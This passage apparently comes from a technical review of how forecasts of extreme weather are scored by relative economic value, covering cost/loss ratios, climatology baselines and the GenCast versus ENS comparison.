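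Scores for AI forecasts can contain similar assumptions. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared single forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind from three AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model. The physics-based model tended to do best when they scored only the occasions when a record occurred, which ignores false alarms much as a user with C/L close to zero would. The AI models generally did better on weighted scores that also count false alarms. One of these scores penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which corresponds roughly to a user with C/L = 0.75. Neither this ratio nor one close to zero is near the ratios reported for severe weather.

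### A peak with few users

The REV curve still peaks where C/L equals the base rate, now 0.0001, and in the example the peak is just under 0.60. The curve rises from zero at C/L = 0.00004 to that peak over such a narrow range that only the falling side is visible on a linear axis.

A logarithmic axis makes the peak visible but can give it too much prominence. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (Ben Bouallègue, 2023) uses one to compare a new warning index with ECMWF's established index for daily rainfall above the local 95th percentile. One and three days ahead, the new index had more value for users with C/L near the base rate, while the established one had more value for users with high ratios. The base rate was about 0.05, a ratio that real users have. At the 99.99th percentile it would be about 0.0001, and an advantage confined to the peak would help almost nobody because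 almost no users have a C/L that low.

A system can also reach a high peak by issuing far too many warnings. A hypothetical second system with H = 0.95 and F = 0.01 has a peak, H − F, of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for the first system. But it gives 100 false alarms per event, so its REV for a user with C/L = 0.05 is −4.3. Ebert and Milne argue that H − F, the Peirce skill score, is the only adequate skill score in the literature for rare and severe events. In the cost-loss model, however, it measures value for a user with C/L = s. Stephenson, Casati and Wilson (2004), in *Verification of Rare Extreme Events*, also warn that forecasters can raise this score for rare events by overforecasting.

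Users might have lower cost/loss ratios (C/L) for rarer events, which would bring them closer to the peak. Ben Bouallègue suggests that the loss from an extreme event is usually large compared with the cost of preventive action, and the new index is designed for users whose C/L falls in proportion to the base rate. He calls that relationship purely theoretical. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, points out that more extreme weather does more local damage but usually affects a smaller area, so C/L could rise or fall. For a user to stay at the peak as the event threshold moves from the 99th to the 99.99th percentile, the loss would have to grow a hundredfold relative to the cost of protection.

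Ensembles may offer little value even to users at the peak. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* reports that the systems it tested provided little if any value at cost-loss ratios below 0.01 for rain, wind and pressure-pattern events. A 50-member ensemble also cannot directly express a probability of 0.0001.

### Reading 0, 0.3 and 1

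Even with perfect forecasts, which give an REV of 1, the user pays C for every event. These forecasts remove 95% of the expense of never protecting when C/L = 0.05, but only half when C/L = 0.5.

An REV of 0.3 means that the forecast achieves 30% of that possible reduction. At C/L = 0.05, the user's average expense falls by 0.3 × 95%, or 28.5%. Systems that warn of very different numbers of events can have the same REV. A system with H = 0.3 and no false alarms has an REV of 0.3, and so does one with H = 0.8 and 9.5 false alarms per event. The second protects the user from many more disasters, but the cost of its false alarms cancels most of the benefit. A user who cares about deaths not counted in L, or about staff who stop responding to warnings, would not consider the two equal.

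An REV of 0 means that following the warnings costs the user as much as never protecting, but the warnings may still contain a lot of information. For example, with H = 0.6 and 11.4 false alarms per event, REV is 0 at C/L = 0.05 but 0.48 at C/L = 0.01. A potential REV of 0, by contrast, means that none of the available decision thresholds would have saved the user money.

### From REV to money

Multiplying REV by the largest possible saving turns it back into money. For a user with C/L above s,

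saving per occasion = REV × s × (L − C).

Suppose opening cooling centres costs a city £5,000, and the city loses £100,000 if extreme heat strikes while they are closed. With s = 0.0001 and an REV of 0.39, following the warnings saves an average of £3.70 per six-hour period compared with never opening the centres, or about £5,400 a year. The city's average yearly cost would be £14,600 if it never opened them, £9,200 if it followed the warnings and £730 if it had perfect forecasts. REV doesn't include the price of the forecast, so a subscription of £6,000 a year would cost the city more than it saved.

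The base rate also matters when comparing REVs for different events. If C and L stayed the same, forecasts with an REV of 0.39 would save 100 times as much per year for heat above the 99th percentile as for heat above the 99.99th. Forecasts of a common event can therefore save more than forecasts of a rare one, even if their REV is lower.

Doubling REV does not halve losses. Suppose the city can choose between two systems.

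| Per 100 events | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 30 | 60 |
| False alarms | 200 | 400 |
| Unprotected events | 70 | 40 |
| Total expense | £8.15 million | £6.30 million |
| REV | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Before rounding, System B has exactly twice the REV of System A. It leaves 43% fewer events unprotected than System A and lowers total expense by 23%. To halve System A's total expense, the city would need a system with an REV of 0.62.

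For the same reason, the 1.9-fold advantage Price and colleagues found for GenCast in next-day extreme heat is not enough to calculate a saving. REVs of 0.10 and 0.19 have that ratio, as do 0.40 and 0.76. For a user who would otherwise never protect, the gain is 9% of the possible saving in the first case and 36% in the second. That user's extra saving per occasion is the difference between the two REVs multiplied by s(L − C).

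Ratios can be especially misleading at long lead times, when REVs are often low. Price and colleagues also measured REV for forecasts of whether a tropical cyclone would be at a given place. For a user with C/L = 0.01, GenCast's REV was 11% higher than ENS's one day ahead, 38% higher at three days and 106% higher at five. These percentages could have risen even if the extra saving had shrunk. If ENS had an REV of 0.60 at one day and 0.05 at five, for example, GenCast's advantage in REV would have fallen from 0.066 to 0.053. If ENS had an REV of zero, the ratio would be undefined, however small GenCast's advantage was.

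### How often a system can warn

Stephenson (2025) concludes that, for vanishingly rare events, a system can have value only if it issues warnings much less often than events occur. Yet forecasters of rare, severe events usually issue more warnings than there are events. Finley, for example, issued 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes. Murphy, quoted by Ebert and Milne, attributed the practice to a widespread view that misses are more serious than false alarms.

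His analysis starts with the total expense S over n independent occasions that all have the same base rate. Its expected value is

E(S) = nsL − ns(L − C)H + n(1 − s)CF.

Here nsL is the expected expense of never protecting, ns(L − C)H is what the hits save, and n(1 − s)CF is what the false alarms waste. The limit on warnings comes from the earlier condition that C/L must be below the share of warnings that come true. If w is the share of all occasions with a warning, the share of warnings that come true is sH/w, so the condition becomes

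w/s < H / (C/L).

The left-hand side is the number of warnings per event, including hits.

Stephenson then lets s approach zero. C/L cannot also approach zero, because the loss has some upper limit, so w has to shrink. Warnings must therefore become rare, as expected for a rare event. For warnings to become rarer than the events, H must also approach zero. Stephenson argues that H typically does, because the most extreme forecasts and the most extreme observations tend to become statistically independent. The limit on warnings per event then approaches zero too.

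H and C/L determine how far a real event is from that limit. The table lists the number of warnings per event at which value falls to zero.

| Hit rate | C/L = 0.01 | C/L = 0.05 | C/L = 0.1 | C/L = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With H = 0.6 and C/L = 0.05, a system can issue up to 12 warnings per event and still save the user money. Warnings have to be rarer than events only if the hit rate is below C/L. This holds however rare the event is, because the limit on warnings per event does not depend on s.

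Stephenson's numerical example has a base rate of 1/30, C/L = 0.1, and a ROC curve on which the odds ratio, [H/(1 − H)] / [F/(1 − F)], is always 10. Average expense is lowest at F = 0.08, where H is 0.48. That gives 2.9 warnings per event, which is below the limit of 4.8, so REV is positive, at 0.21.

Extending the example to much rarer events would be too pessimistic, because it holds the odds ratio at 10. At that ratio, forecasts would have no value to this user for any event rarer than about 1 in 91. But when Stephenson, Casati and Wilson studied 6,226 Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, they found that the odds ratio rose as events became rarer. The system with H = 0.6 and b = 4 at the 99.99th percentile has an odds ratio of about 3,700.

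In their model, H is proportional to the base rate raised to a power k, so hit rates fall as events become rarer. They mark values of 1/4 and 3/7 for k in the rainfall example. Suppose a system issues one warning per event and has a hit rate of 0.6 for a 1-in-100 event. For a 1-in-10,000 event, its hit rate would be 0.19 if k is 1/4 and 0.08 if k is 3/7. A user with C/L = 0.05 could still afford at least one warning per event in either case. A user with C/L = 0.1 could not if k is 3/7, so Stephenson's conclusion would already apply to that user. It would apply to the user with C/L = 0.05 at about 1 in 33,000 if k is 3/7, but only at about 1 in 2 million if k is 1/4.

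Recent heat forecasts suggest that hit rates can stay well above typical cost/loss ratios. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts for 2022 up to five days ahead, counting a record when the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that grid cell, month and hour. Between 39% and 45% of records were above every member of ENS, compared with 9–17% for the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2. A user who acted whenever at least one member forecast a record would have had a hit rate of 55–61% with ENS and 83–91% with WeatherNext 2. At C/L = 0.05, a user with even the lowest of these hit rates would break even at 11 warnings per event, but the number of false alarms cannot be calculated from these figures. In a stable climate, such a record would occur about once in 1,200 occasions, so these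 events are more common than exceedances of the 99.99th percentile.

Some systems forecast extremes less often than they happen, but not because this suits the user. Biegert and colleagues found that single forecasts from AI models did this, and that most of their errors were misses. Training these models to minimise squared error encourages them to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is seldom extreme. The researchers traced the differences in score mainly to poor calibration rather than a weaker ability to tell dangerous days from ordinary ones. A user with a low C/L could therefore recover some of the lost value by acting at a lower forecast temperature.

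### Limiting the worst losses

REV measures average expense, but when an event is rare, a user's actual expense can vary widely around that average. Stephenson shows that for a very rare event, the ratio of the standard deviation of total expense to its mean approaches 1/√(ns), where ns is the expected number of events. For a 99.99th-percentile event and a year of six-hourly values, ns is 0.146, so the standard deviation is about 2.6 times the mean. The user pays nothing in most years but at least L in an occasional year.

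A user who could not survive a very bad year may want to limit the largest plausible expense instead of the average expense. Stephenson measures this with Value-at-Risk, the amount that total expense exceeds with some small probability, such as 1%. In his example of 30 daily forecasts, the false alarm rate that minimises this amount is 0.23, almost three times the rate that minimises average expense. The table below uses his formulas, including a normal approximation for the last column, with L = 100 and C = 10.

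| Policy | Warnings per event | REV | Average monthly expense | Expense exceeded in 1% of months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 0 | 0 | 100 | 329 |
| Minimise average expense | 2.9 | 0.21 | 81 | 250 |
| Minimise Value-at-Risk | 7.4 | 0.01 | 99 | 225 |
| Always protect | 30 | −2.22 | 300 | 300 |

The cautious user gives up nearly all the average saving for a better outcome in the worst months. The warnings reduce the 1-in-100 expense by about a third compared with never protecting, even though an REV of 0.01 makes them look almost worthless. The approximation is rough because losses come in multiples of 100. A user who never protects has a 1.7% chance of at least four events in a month, and so of paying 400 or more.

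Richardson reaches a similar conclusion by replacing money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the user. The formula for value stays the same, except that a ratio of utilities replaces the cost/loss ratio. Someone who particularly fears a large loss should act at a lower probability than C/L. In Stephenson's example, the user who minimises Value-at-Risk chooses the same warnings as someone who minimises average expense with C/L of about 0.035 instead of 0.1. A simple way to allow for caution is therefore to read an REV curve at a lower ratio than the financial one.

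Stephenson finds that the gap between the two optimal false alarm rates widens as events become rarer. But a forecast may not eliminate the worst outcome. If 99.99th-percentile events were independent, the chance of at least one in a year of six-hourly values would be 13.6%. Warnings with a hit rate of 0.6 would reduce the chance of an unprotected event to 5.7%, and getting it below 1% would require a hit rate of at least 0.93. Real heat extremes come in runs, and Stephenson notes that this dependence generally makes total losses even more variable.

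## Synthetic tests of the climatology baseline

A test of REV usually combines many places and dates, and the event may be much more common in some than in others. If the climatology baseline uses one base rate for all of them, a forecast can score above 0 just by giving higher probabilities where and when the event is common. Users who know their own climate gain nothing from that. Real forecasts mix this effect with genuine skill, so it is easiest to see in synthetic weather data, where the researcher knows how much skill the forecast has.

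### Two islands with unpredictable weather

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined an ocean planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather. The daily maximum temperature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +μ on island 1 and −μ on island 2. The event is a temperature above 0. For each day, they drew a 100-member ensemble from the island's own distribution, independently of that day's temperature, so the forecasts contained no information beyond the island's climate. They generated 40,000 days per island for each value of μ.

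They then combined the islands and calculated three common scores: the Brier skill score, a skill score based on the area under the ROC curve, and the equitable threat score. The equitable threat score applies to yes/no forecasts, so they calculated it from a single random forecast per day. It measures hits as a share of all hits, misses and false alarms, after subtracting the hits expected by chance. All three scores should have been 0 for every μ, but they rose as the islands' climates grew more different, until random forecasts looked nearly perfect.

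This happens because the event occurs on half of all days across the two islands combined, so the climatological reference is a probability of 0.5 everywhere. With μ = 1, the temperature is above 0 on 84% of days on island 1 and 16% on island 2, and the ensembles give roughly those probabilities. These probabilities are much closer to the outcomes than 0.5 is, which produces a Brier skill score of about 0.46. The score rises to about 0.91 with μ = 2.

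Hamill and Juras wrote that the same effect can be assumed to occur in economic value diagrams, but they did not calculate any. Their slides for a talk of the same title also list "potential economic value" among the measures that varying climates can inflate. In the island example with μ = 1, a user with C/L = 0.5 who acts on probabilities above 50% protects every day on island 1 and never on island 2. The hit rate is 0.84 and the false alarm rate is 0.16, so REV is 0.68, even though anyone with a few years of temperature records could have followed the same policy.

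In another experiment, Hamill and Juras showed that combining places can also give them very unequal weight. Both islands now had an average temperature of 0, and the event was a temperature above 2. Forecasts for island 1 were still random, while those for island 2 had a correlation of 0.9 with the weather. When the event was about equally common on both islands, the equitable threat score was roughly 0 on island 1, 0.42 on island 2 and 0.19 for the two combined. The researchers then tripled the standard deviation on island 2, so the event happened there on 26% of days. The score for island 2 rose to 0.53. The combined score rose much more, from 0.19 to 0.50, because island 2 now supplied more than 98% of the hits.

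Real forecasts show a similar effect. Hamill and Juras examined one- to two-day forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in 24 hours over the contiguous United States, for January and February of 1979–2003. The equitable threat score was about 0.42 when they put all grid points in one table. It fell to about 0.28 for the same forecasts when they divided the points into six groups by how often such rain fell, scored each group separately and averaged the results.

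A conference abstract by Hamill and Juras, *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*, calls this an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combined data show a pattern that is absent from the separate groups. One could object that the combined score is correct and uses a different definition of climatology. Hamill and Juras respond in their slides that researchers can calculate scores this way but shouldn't, because it leads to false conclusions about skill and makes real differences between systems harder to see. For REV, the objection has some force if one authority must adopt the same fixed policy everywhere, but little if a user can look up the local record.

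### Two sites and one base rate

This example shows how large the effect on REV can be for a realistic cost/loss ratio. An event has a base rate of 0.10 at site A and 0.001 at site B. Users at both sites have C = 5 and L = 100, so C/L is 0.05. The table gives their expenses over 1,000 occasions at each site.

| | Site A | Site B | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Always protect | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
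| Never protect | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| Cheaper policy at each site | 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 |
| Perfect forecast | 500 | 5 | 505 |

The pooled base rate is 0.0505, just above C/L, so the pooled climatological policy is to protect always and everywhere, at a cost of 10,000. Now take a "forecast" that gives a probability of 10% at site A and 0.1% at site B every day. Its users always protect at A and never at B, at a cost of 5,100. Its REV is

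(10,000 − 5,100) / (10,000 − 505) = 0.52.

The constant probabilities have an REV of 0 against a local baseline, which applies the cheaper policy at each site. Against the pooled baseline, random ensembles like those of Hamill and Juras would do almost as well as the constant probabilities. Their REV would be about 0.50 with 50 members drawn from each site's climate and the best decision threshold.

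The pooled baseline also makes good and mediocre systems look more alike. In this example,

pooled REV = 0.52 + 0.48 × local REV.

Systems with local REVs of 0.3 and 0.6 would have pooled REVs of 0.66 and 0.81. The better system still has the higher REV, but it is 1.2 times the other's instead of twice. This is another reason not to rely on the ratio between two REVs.

The money saved by switching systems does not have this problem. If two systems are tested on the same events, the climatological expense cancels when one system's saving is subtracted from the other's. The better system here saves about 1,380 more over the 2,000 occasions, whichever baseline is used. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) also recommends reporting such raw differences because dividing by a reference score can introduce bias when there are few forecasts. In one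 of its examples, two equally accurate systems have an expected skill score of −0.25 after ten forecasts, although it should be 0.

Pooling changes the baseline only for users whose cost/loss ratio lies between the lowest and highest base rates in the test, here 0.001 and 0.10. At C/L = 0.2, for example, never protecting is the cheaper policy at both sites and for the two combined, so the pooled and local baselines are identical. A map of how often the event happens is therefore enough to show which part of an REV curve pooling could inflate.

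### What local percentiles leave unequal

Hamill and Juras propose two remedies. One is to group places with similar base rates and score each group separately, averaging the results if a single figure is needed. The other is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as exceeding a given percentile of the local record. On their two islands, replacing "above 0" with "above the island's own median" would have returned all the scores to 0.

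Many recent tests of AI systems, including *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, already define extremes by local percentiles. *MW-Nowcast* instead uses fixed rain rates and combines the grid cells and issue times within a region, so its baseline is the same for wetter and drier cells.

Even when all places have the same base rate over the year, the base rate can vary by season. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, calculated temperature percentiles for each grid point over all calendar months, and they note that the chance of crossing such a threshold then varies with the season. At a place with cold winters, temperatures exceed a high percentile only in summer and, if the data include several times of day, nearly always in the afternoon. Hamill and Juras warned that mixing seasons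 or times of day can distort scores in the same way as mixing places.

*Xaurora* (2026), which presents an AI ensemble system, shows how this can arise in practice. It defines a hot extreme as a daily maximum above the 95th percentile of all daily maxima in the grid cell's record, and its Brier skill score uses a constant climatological probability of 0.05. Suppose all the hot extremes at some place fall within one quarter of the year. Without any weather forecast, a calendar that gives a 20% chance on every day of that quarter and 0% on every other day would have a Brier skill score of 0.16 and, for a user with C/L = 0.05, an REV of 0.79.

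Redefining the event can remove the seasonal difference. The monthly and hourly thresholds of Wessel and colleagues make an exceedance about equally likely in January and July, or at midnight and midday. This helps test whether a system can predict unusual warmth, but it also counts a mild January night as a heat extreme, which is irrelevant to a city deciding whether to open cooling centres. Hamill and Juras acknowledged that redefining the event may leave the researcher's original question unanswered. For dangerous heat, keeping one threshold for the whole year and making the baseline seasonal is usually better.

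Warming also makes the years that set the threshold differ from the years of the test. Biegert, Allen and colleagues compared 2020 with an archive covering 1979–2019 and found 28,490 monthly heat records but only 3,500 cold ones. In a stable climate, the two numbers should have been similar. A percentile threshold based on older data can therefore have a higher base rate today than the percentile implies, and the increase may vary by location.

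A forecast can gain credit for capturing this trend. Barnston (2010) found that seasonal forecasts were generally more skilful for temperature than for rainfall, partly because they correctly raised the probability of above-normal temperatures in a warming climate. Forecasts can gain REV in the same way if the baseline policy comes from old data. For example, the temperature might now exceed an old 90th percentile on 15% of occasions. A user with C/L = 0.12 who trusts the old frequency of 10% will never protect. Compared with that policy, always protecting has an REV of 0.23, although it requires only an up-to-date base rate. Calculating the base rate from the test period removes the average effect of warming, but not differences in warming between places or seasons.

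### What a calendar is worth at the 99.99th percentile

On average, 0.146 of the 1,460 six-hourly slots in a year exceed the all-year 99.99th percentile. If all exceedances fall in the same 30 slots each year, for example the mid-afternoon slot on 30 midsummer days, the base rate in those slots is 0.146/30, or about 0.0049, which is about 49 times the all-year rate. The base rate in the rest of the year is 0.

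Take a user with C/L = 0.001 and set L to 1. The all-year base rate of 0.0001 is below C/L, so the all-year climatological policy is never to protect, at an average cost of 0.146 a year. Protecting in the 30 slots costs 30 × 0.001 = 0.03 and prevents every loss. A perfect forecast would cost 0.000146. The calendar's REV is therefore

(0.146 − 0.03) / (0.146 − 0.000146) = 0.80.

For a user with C/L = 0.05, protecting in all 30 slots would cost 1.5 a year to avoid an average loss of 0.146. This user should ignore the calendar and never protect, so the REV is 0.

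| C/L | Best use of the calendar | REV against all-year baseline | REV against seasonal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Protect in the 30 slots | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.001 | Protect in the 30 slots | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.002 | Protect in the 30 slots | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0.004 | Protect in the 30 slots | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Never protect | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Never protect | 0 | 0 |

On a logarithmic axis, the calendar's REV curve would look impressive, with a peak of 0.98. Only users with cost/loss ratios below 0.0049, the base rate in the 30 slots, would benefit. A high peak at the 99.99th percentile is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill unless the baseline is seasonal.

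The same calculation shows when the season matters to users with more typical ratios. If exceedances are spread evenly over n slots a year, a user who would otherwise never protect benefits from the calendar only if the base rate in those slots is above C/L. So n must be smaller than the number of exceedances per year divided by C/L. The table gives that limit.

| Event threshold | Exceedances per year | Limit at C/L = 0.01 | Limit at C/L = 0.05 | Limit at C/L = 0.2 |
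|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 14.6 | 1,460 slots | 292 slots | 73 slots |
| 99.9th percentile | 1.46 | 146 slots | 29 slots | 7 slots |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.146 | 15 slots | 3 slots | Less than 1 slot |

At the 99th percentile, a seasonal baseline matters for many ordinary users. If all the exceedances fall on the afternoons of two summer months, or about 60 slots, protecting on all of those afternoons has an REV of 0.84 for a user with C/L = 0.05. At the 99.9th percentile, protecting on the same afternoons would have no value for that user but an REV of 0.60 for one with C/L = 0.01. At the 99.99th, even the user with C/L = 0.01 would benefit only if the exceedances fell in fewer than 15 slots a year.

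So for users with cost/loss ratios of 0.01 to 0.2, an all-year baseline is nearly always good enough at the 99.99th percentile. The same applies to the single base rate for all places and dates in Price and colleagues' GenCast test. A seasonal baseline is needed for ratios below about 0.01, and for much more of the curve when the event is more common.

### Computing a seasonal baseline

The seasonal baseline is the best policy available to someone with a calendar, a clock and a record of the local climate. This fits the definition in Briggs and Ruppert, *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, where skill is improvement over the best naive prediction. That prediction depends on both the base rate and the user's losses. To calculate the baseline, a researcher keeps the event threshold unchanged and divides the occasions into groups by place, time of year and hour.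 If group k contains a share w_k of all occasions and has base rate s_k, the climatological expense is

E_clim = Σ w_k min(C, s_k L).

The expense of a perfect forecast is still C multiplied by the overall base rate, and the REV formula does not change. The pooled baseline applies the minimum only once, to the average base rate, so its expense is never lower than the seasonal baseline's. REV against the seasonal baseline is therefore never higher than REV against the pooled one.

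The base rates used to choose the policy should come from years outside the test, because otherwise the baseline benefits from hindsight. In the extreme case of one occasion per group, s_k is either 0 or 1, and the "climatological" policy becomes a perfect forecast. Hamill and Juras likewise point out that small samples can make the reference look too accurate and the forecast too poor. The safer method is to protect in group k if its earlier base rate is above C/L, then add up what that policy would have cost in the test years.

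Earlier years may not contain enough events either. Thirty years of six-hourly data include only about four exceedances of the 99.99th percentile at each place. Dividing these among 12 months and four times of day would leave most of the 48 groups empty, and the percentile itself is also uncertain. The researcher can combine neighbouring dates and places with similar climates, or fit a smooth seasonal curve to the event frequency. A trend term or a more recent reference period can allow for warming.

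Some studies construct the climatology baseline as a forecast. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) resamples past satellite rainfall estimates to form a 50-member climatological ensemble, then calculates its Brier score in the same way as the AI system's. The two scores can be compared directly, but most 50-member ensembles would give a very rare event a probability of 0, so it would be better to estimate base rates from the whole record.

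The groups can be combined by adding their expenses or by averaging their REVs. Adding expenses gives the most weight to the groups with the most to save. In the two-site example, site A accounts for 4,500 of the 4,595 that perfect forecasts could save compared with local climatology. If a system were perfect at A and no better than local climatology at B, adding expenses would give an REV of 0.98, while averaging the two REVs would give 0.5. Adding expenses is the right choice for estimating total savings when users at each site have the same costs and losses. Averaging shows how well the system does at a typical site, but a group with no events in the test has no defined REV, which would exclude most places at the 99.99th percentile.

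With a local or seasonal baseline, potential REV can also fall below 0. A single decision threshold for both sites can reproduce "always protect" or "never protect" everywhere, but with an uninformative forecast it cannot reproduce "protect at A but not at B". The two-site user's lowest possible expense would then be 10,000, compared with 5,100 under local climatology, which gives a potential REV of −1.07. Calibrating the probabilities separately for each site, or using a separate threshold for each, would bring potential REV back to 0.

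Hamill and Juras recommend testing any measure of skill before using it, by checking that a purely climatological forecast scores zero. For REV, this means running the local or seasonal base rates through the same code as the real forecasts. If the two-site example returns 0.52, the code is still using one base rate for both sites.

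## Gridded comparisons of forecast systems

In a synthetic test, the researcher sets each forecast's skill in advance. Nobody knows the skill of real forecasts, so researchers run two systems over the same past period and compare their REVs. They usually do this on a global grid, with an analysis as the truth. Besides the forecasts, the result then depends on the analysis, the definition of the event and the times of day tested. All three matter in the comparison of GenCast with ENS.

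### How the GenCast test works

Price and colleagues trained GenCast on data up to 2018 and fixed all their choices before testing it on 2019. They started a 50-member forecast every 12 hours, for a total of 730 forecasts, and compared GenCast with the 50 perturbed members of ENS. At the time, ENS ran on a 0.2° grid, so they converted its forecasts to GenCast's 0.25° grid, which has about a million cells.

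The event threshold for heat was the 99.99th percentile of temperature two metres above the surface, calculated separately for each cell from six-hourly values for 2016–2022. Those seven years contain only about one exceedance per cell. They include the test year, 2019, so a forecaster at the time could not have known the threshold, but this is unlikely to favour either system.

For each decision threshold, they sorted the cells into hits, false alarms, misses and correct negatives. They then summed each group over the globe, weighting cells by area, so a cell at 60° latitude counts half as much as one at the equator. They averaged these global tables over all start times before calculating potential REV.

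The base rate comes from the same global table, which makes little difference at this percentile for cost/loss ratios of 0.01 to 0.2. But using one table for the whole world has two other effects.

In these comparisons, all places must share a decision threshold. Suppose ENS forecasts temperatures slightly too low over some deserts and too high along some coasts. No single threshold can correct both errors, but a forecasting centre can calibrate each place separately. Potential REV therefore compensates for poor calibration only when the error is similar everywhere. Local calibration could remove some of either system's shortfall.

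The table also includes the sea. Heat extremes defined by a local percentile are equally rare everywhere, and water covers about 71% of the Earth, so about 71% of them, by area, should be over water, where nobody opens cooling centres. Price and colleagues do not separate land from sea, so their REV for heat could be higher or lower than the REV for places where people live.

They used a block bootstrap to test whether a difference in REV could be due to chance. They first reduced each start time to one global table per system, giving two series of 730 tables. They then drew blocks of consecutive tables at random, joined them into an artificial year and calculated the difference in REV between the systems. They repeated this 10,000 times and called the difference significant if a 95% confidence interval from these results excluded zero.

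Drawing blocks instead of single tables keeps the days of a heatwave together. Averaging over the globe first prevents a heatwave that covers thousands of cells from counting as thousands of separate pieces of evidence. Even so, all the draws come from 2019, which had few independent episodes of such rare heat.

The comparison used a separate significance test for each variable, event threshold, lead time and cost/loss ratio. A long run of significant results along one curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because users with similar cost/loss ratios often act on the same warnings of the same events.

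### Results for heat, cold, wind and pressure

GenCast's REV for next-day extreme heat was 1.9 times that of ENS at C/L = 0.05, and it was also higher at other cost/loss ratios and at five and seven days. Price and colleagues repeated the test for heat at the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, for strong wind at all three heat thresholds, and for cold and low air pressure at the 1st, 0.1st and 0.01st percentiles. GenCast was significantly better up to seven days ahead in many of these cases and up to 15 days ahead in some, but other differences were not significant.

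These figures come from the preprint, in which each GenCast member started from a slightly altered ERA5 state. In the version published in *Nature*, *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), all members start from the same ERA5 state and differ only through the random noise that GenCast adds at each step. Tests in the preprint had already shown that this change made very little difference to standard scores.

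The main text in *Nature* states that GenCast had significantly higher REV than ENS for heat and wind above the 99.99th percentile one, five and seven days ahead, for every cost/loss ratio at which either system beat climatology. This confirms the direction of the preprint's result, but the main text does not repeat the ratio of 1.9, so the figure for the size of the advantage at C/L = 0.05 comes from the preprint.

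GenCast also had better Brier skill scores in both versions, with a few more exceptions in *Nature*. There, its advantage was not significant for wind above the 99.99th percentile beyond seven days, or for the rarest low-pressure events at some lead times.

GenCast's advantage in forecasting heat may come partly from the spread of its members. The preprint shows that ENS was somewhat underdispersed for two-metre temperature. Its members were too similar to one another, so more extremes fell outside the whole ensemble. If no member forecasts an event, users are protected only if their decision threshold has them act every time, which is far too expensive for most of them. Wessel and colleagues found that a large share of heat records were above every ENS member, which is consistent with this explanation.

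### The tropical cyclone test

For cyclones, the event is that a storm's centre lies in a particular cell at a particular time. The cells measure 1° by 1°, or about 111 km across at the equator. Price and colleagues chose this size because forecasters often define a cyclone strike by a radius of 120 km.

Both systems forecast pressure, wind and temperature, and a separate program called TempestExtremes finds the cyclones in those forecasts. It looks for points of low surface pressure beneath a core of warm air and links them from one time step to the next into tracks. To count as a cyclone, a track must last at least 54 hours and have strong enough winds for part of that time. Price and colleagues applied the program with the same settings to every member of both ensembles, and used only every second step of ENS to match GenCast's 12-hour steps. The forecast probability for a grid cell is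 the share of members with a cyclone centre in that cell.

GenCast's advantages of 11%, 38% and 106% at one, three and five days apply to a user with C/L = 0.01. The improvement was significant over a broad range of cost/loss ratios at one day, and mainly for low ratios at longer lead times, up to seven days. At five days it was also significant for some high ratios, but only because GenCast had a tiny REV and ENS had exactly zero, a difference too small to benefit users much.

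Price and colleagues report in *Nature* that GenCast had higher REV than the system they compared it with at all cost/loss ratios except large ones at which neither system beat climatology. The improvements were significant in almost all cases for lead times up to seven days.

A cyclone centre in a given one-degree cell is even rarer than heat above the 99.99th percentile. ERA5 contains an average of 1.51 cyclones at a time, and the world has about 65,000 such cells, so about one cell in 43,000 contains a centre. Cyclones also keep to certain seas and seasons, but at C/L = 0.01 a system should not gain value over the global baseline merely by knowing where they form. Even if all the cyclone positions in a year fell in the same 1,000 cells during the same four months, the base rate there would be about 0.005, below the cost-loss ratio, so never protecting would still be the cheaper policy.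 At a ratio of 0.001, knowing only where and when cyclones form could have considerable value.

A ratio of 0.01 is also close to the lowest that 50 members can resolve. For a user with a lower ratio, the most cautious option short of always protecting is to protect whenever at least one member forecasts the event.

The event counts only the cell containing the storm's centre at each 12-hour step, although the danger extends beyond that cell and that moment. A forecast that puts the centre one cell away from its true position produces a miss and a false alarm, even if both cells have damaging winds. A storm moving at 20 km/h travels 240 km between steps, so its centre can cross a cell without being counted there. The REV therefore measures the value of predicting the centre's position at fixed times. An evacuation planner would need a test based on damaging wind or flooding over a longer period.

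### Different analyses, different events

Price and colleagues graded GenCast against ERA5 and ENS against HRES-fc0, a dataset of the operational analyses that ECMWF uses to start its high-resolution forecast. Each system was therefore graded against the analysis it starts from. Grading both against the same analysis would penalise the system that starts from a different one for differences between the analyses as well as for forecast errors.

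But this means the two systems are scored on different events. The tracking program found an average of 1.85 cyclones at a time in HRES-fc0, against 1.51 in ERA5, so the base rate for ENS was 23% higher. Price and colleagues reply that REV accounts for this because it measures each forecast against climatology and a perfect forecast for the same set of events.

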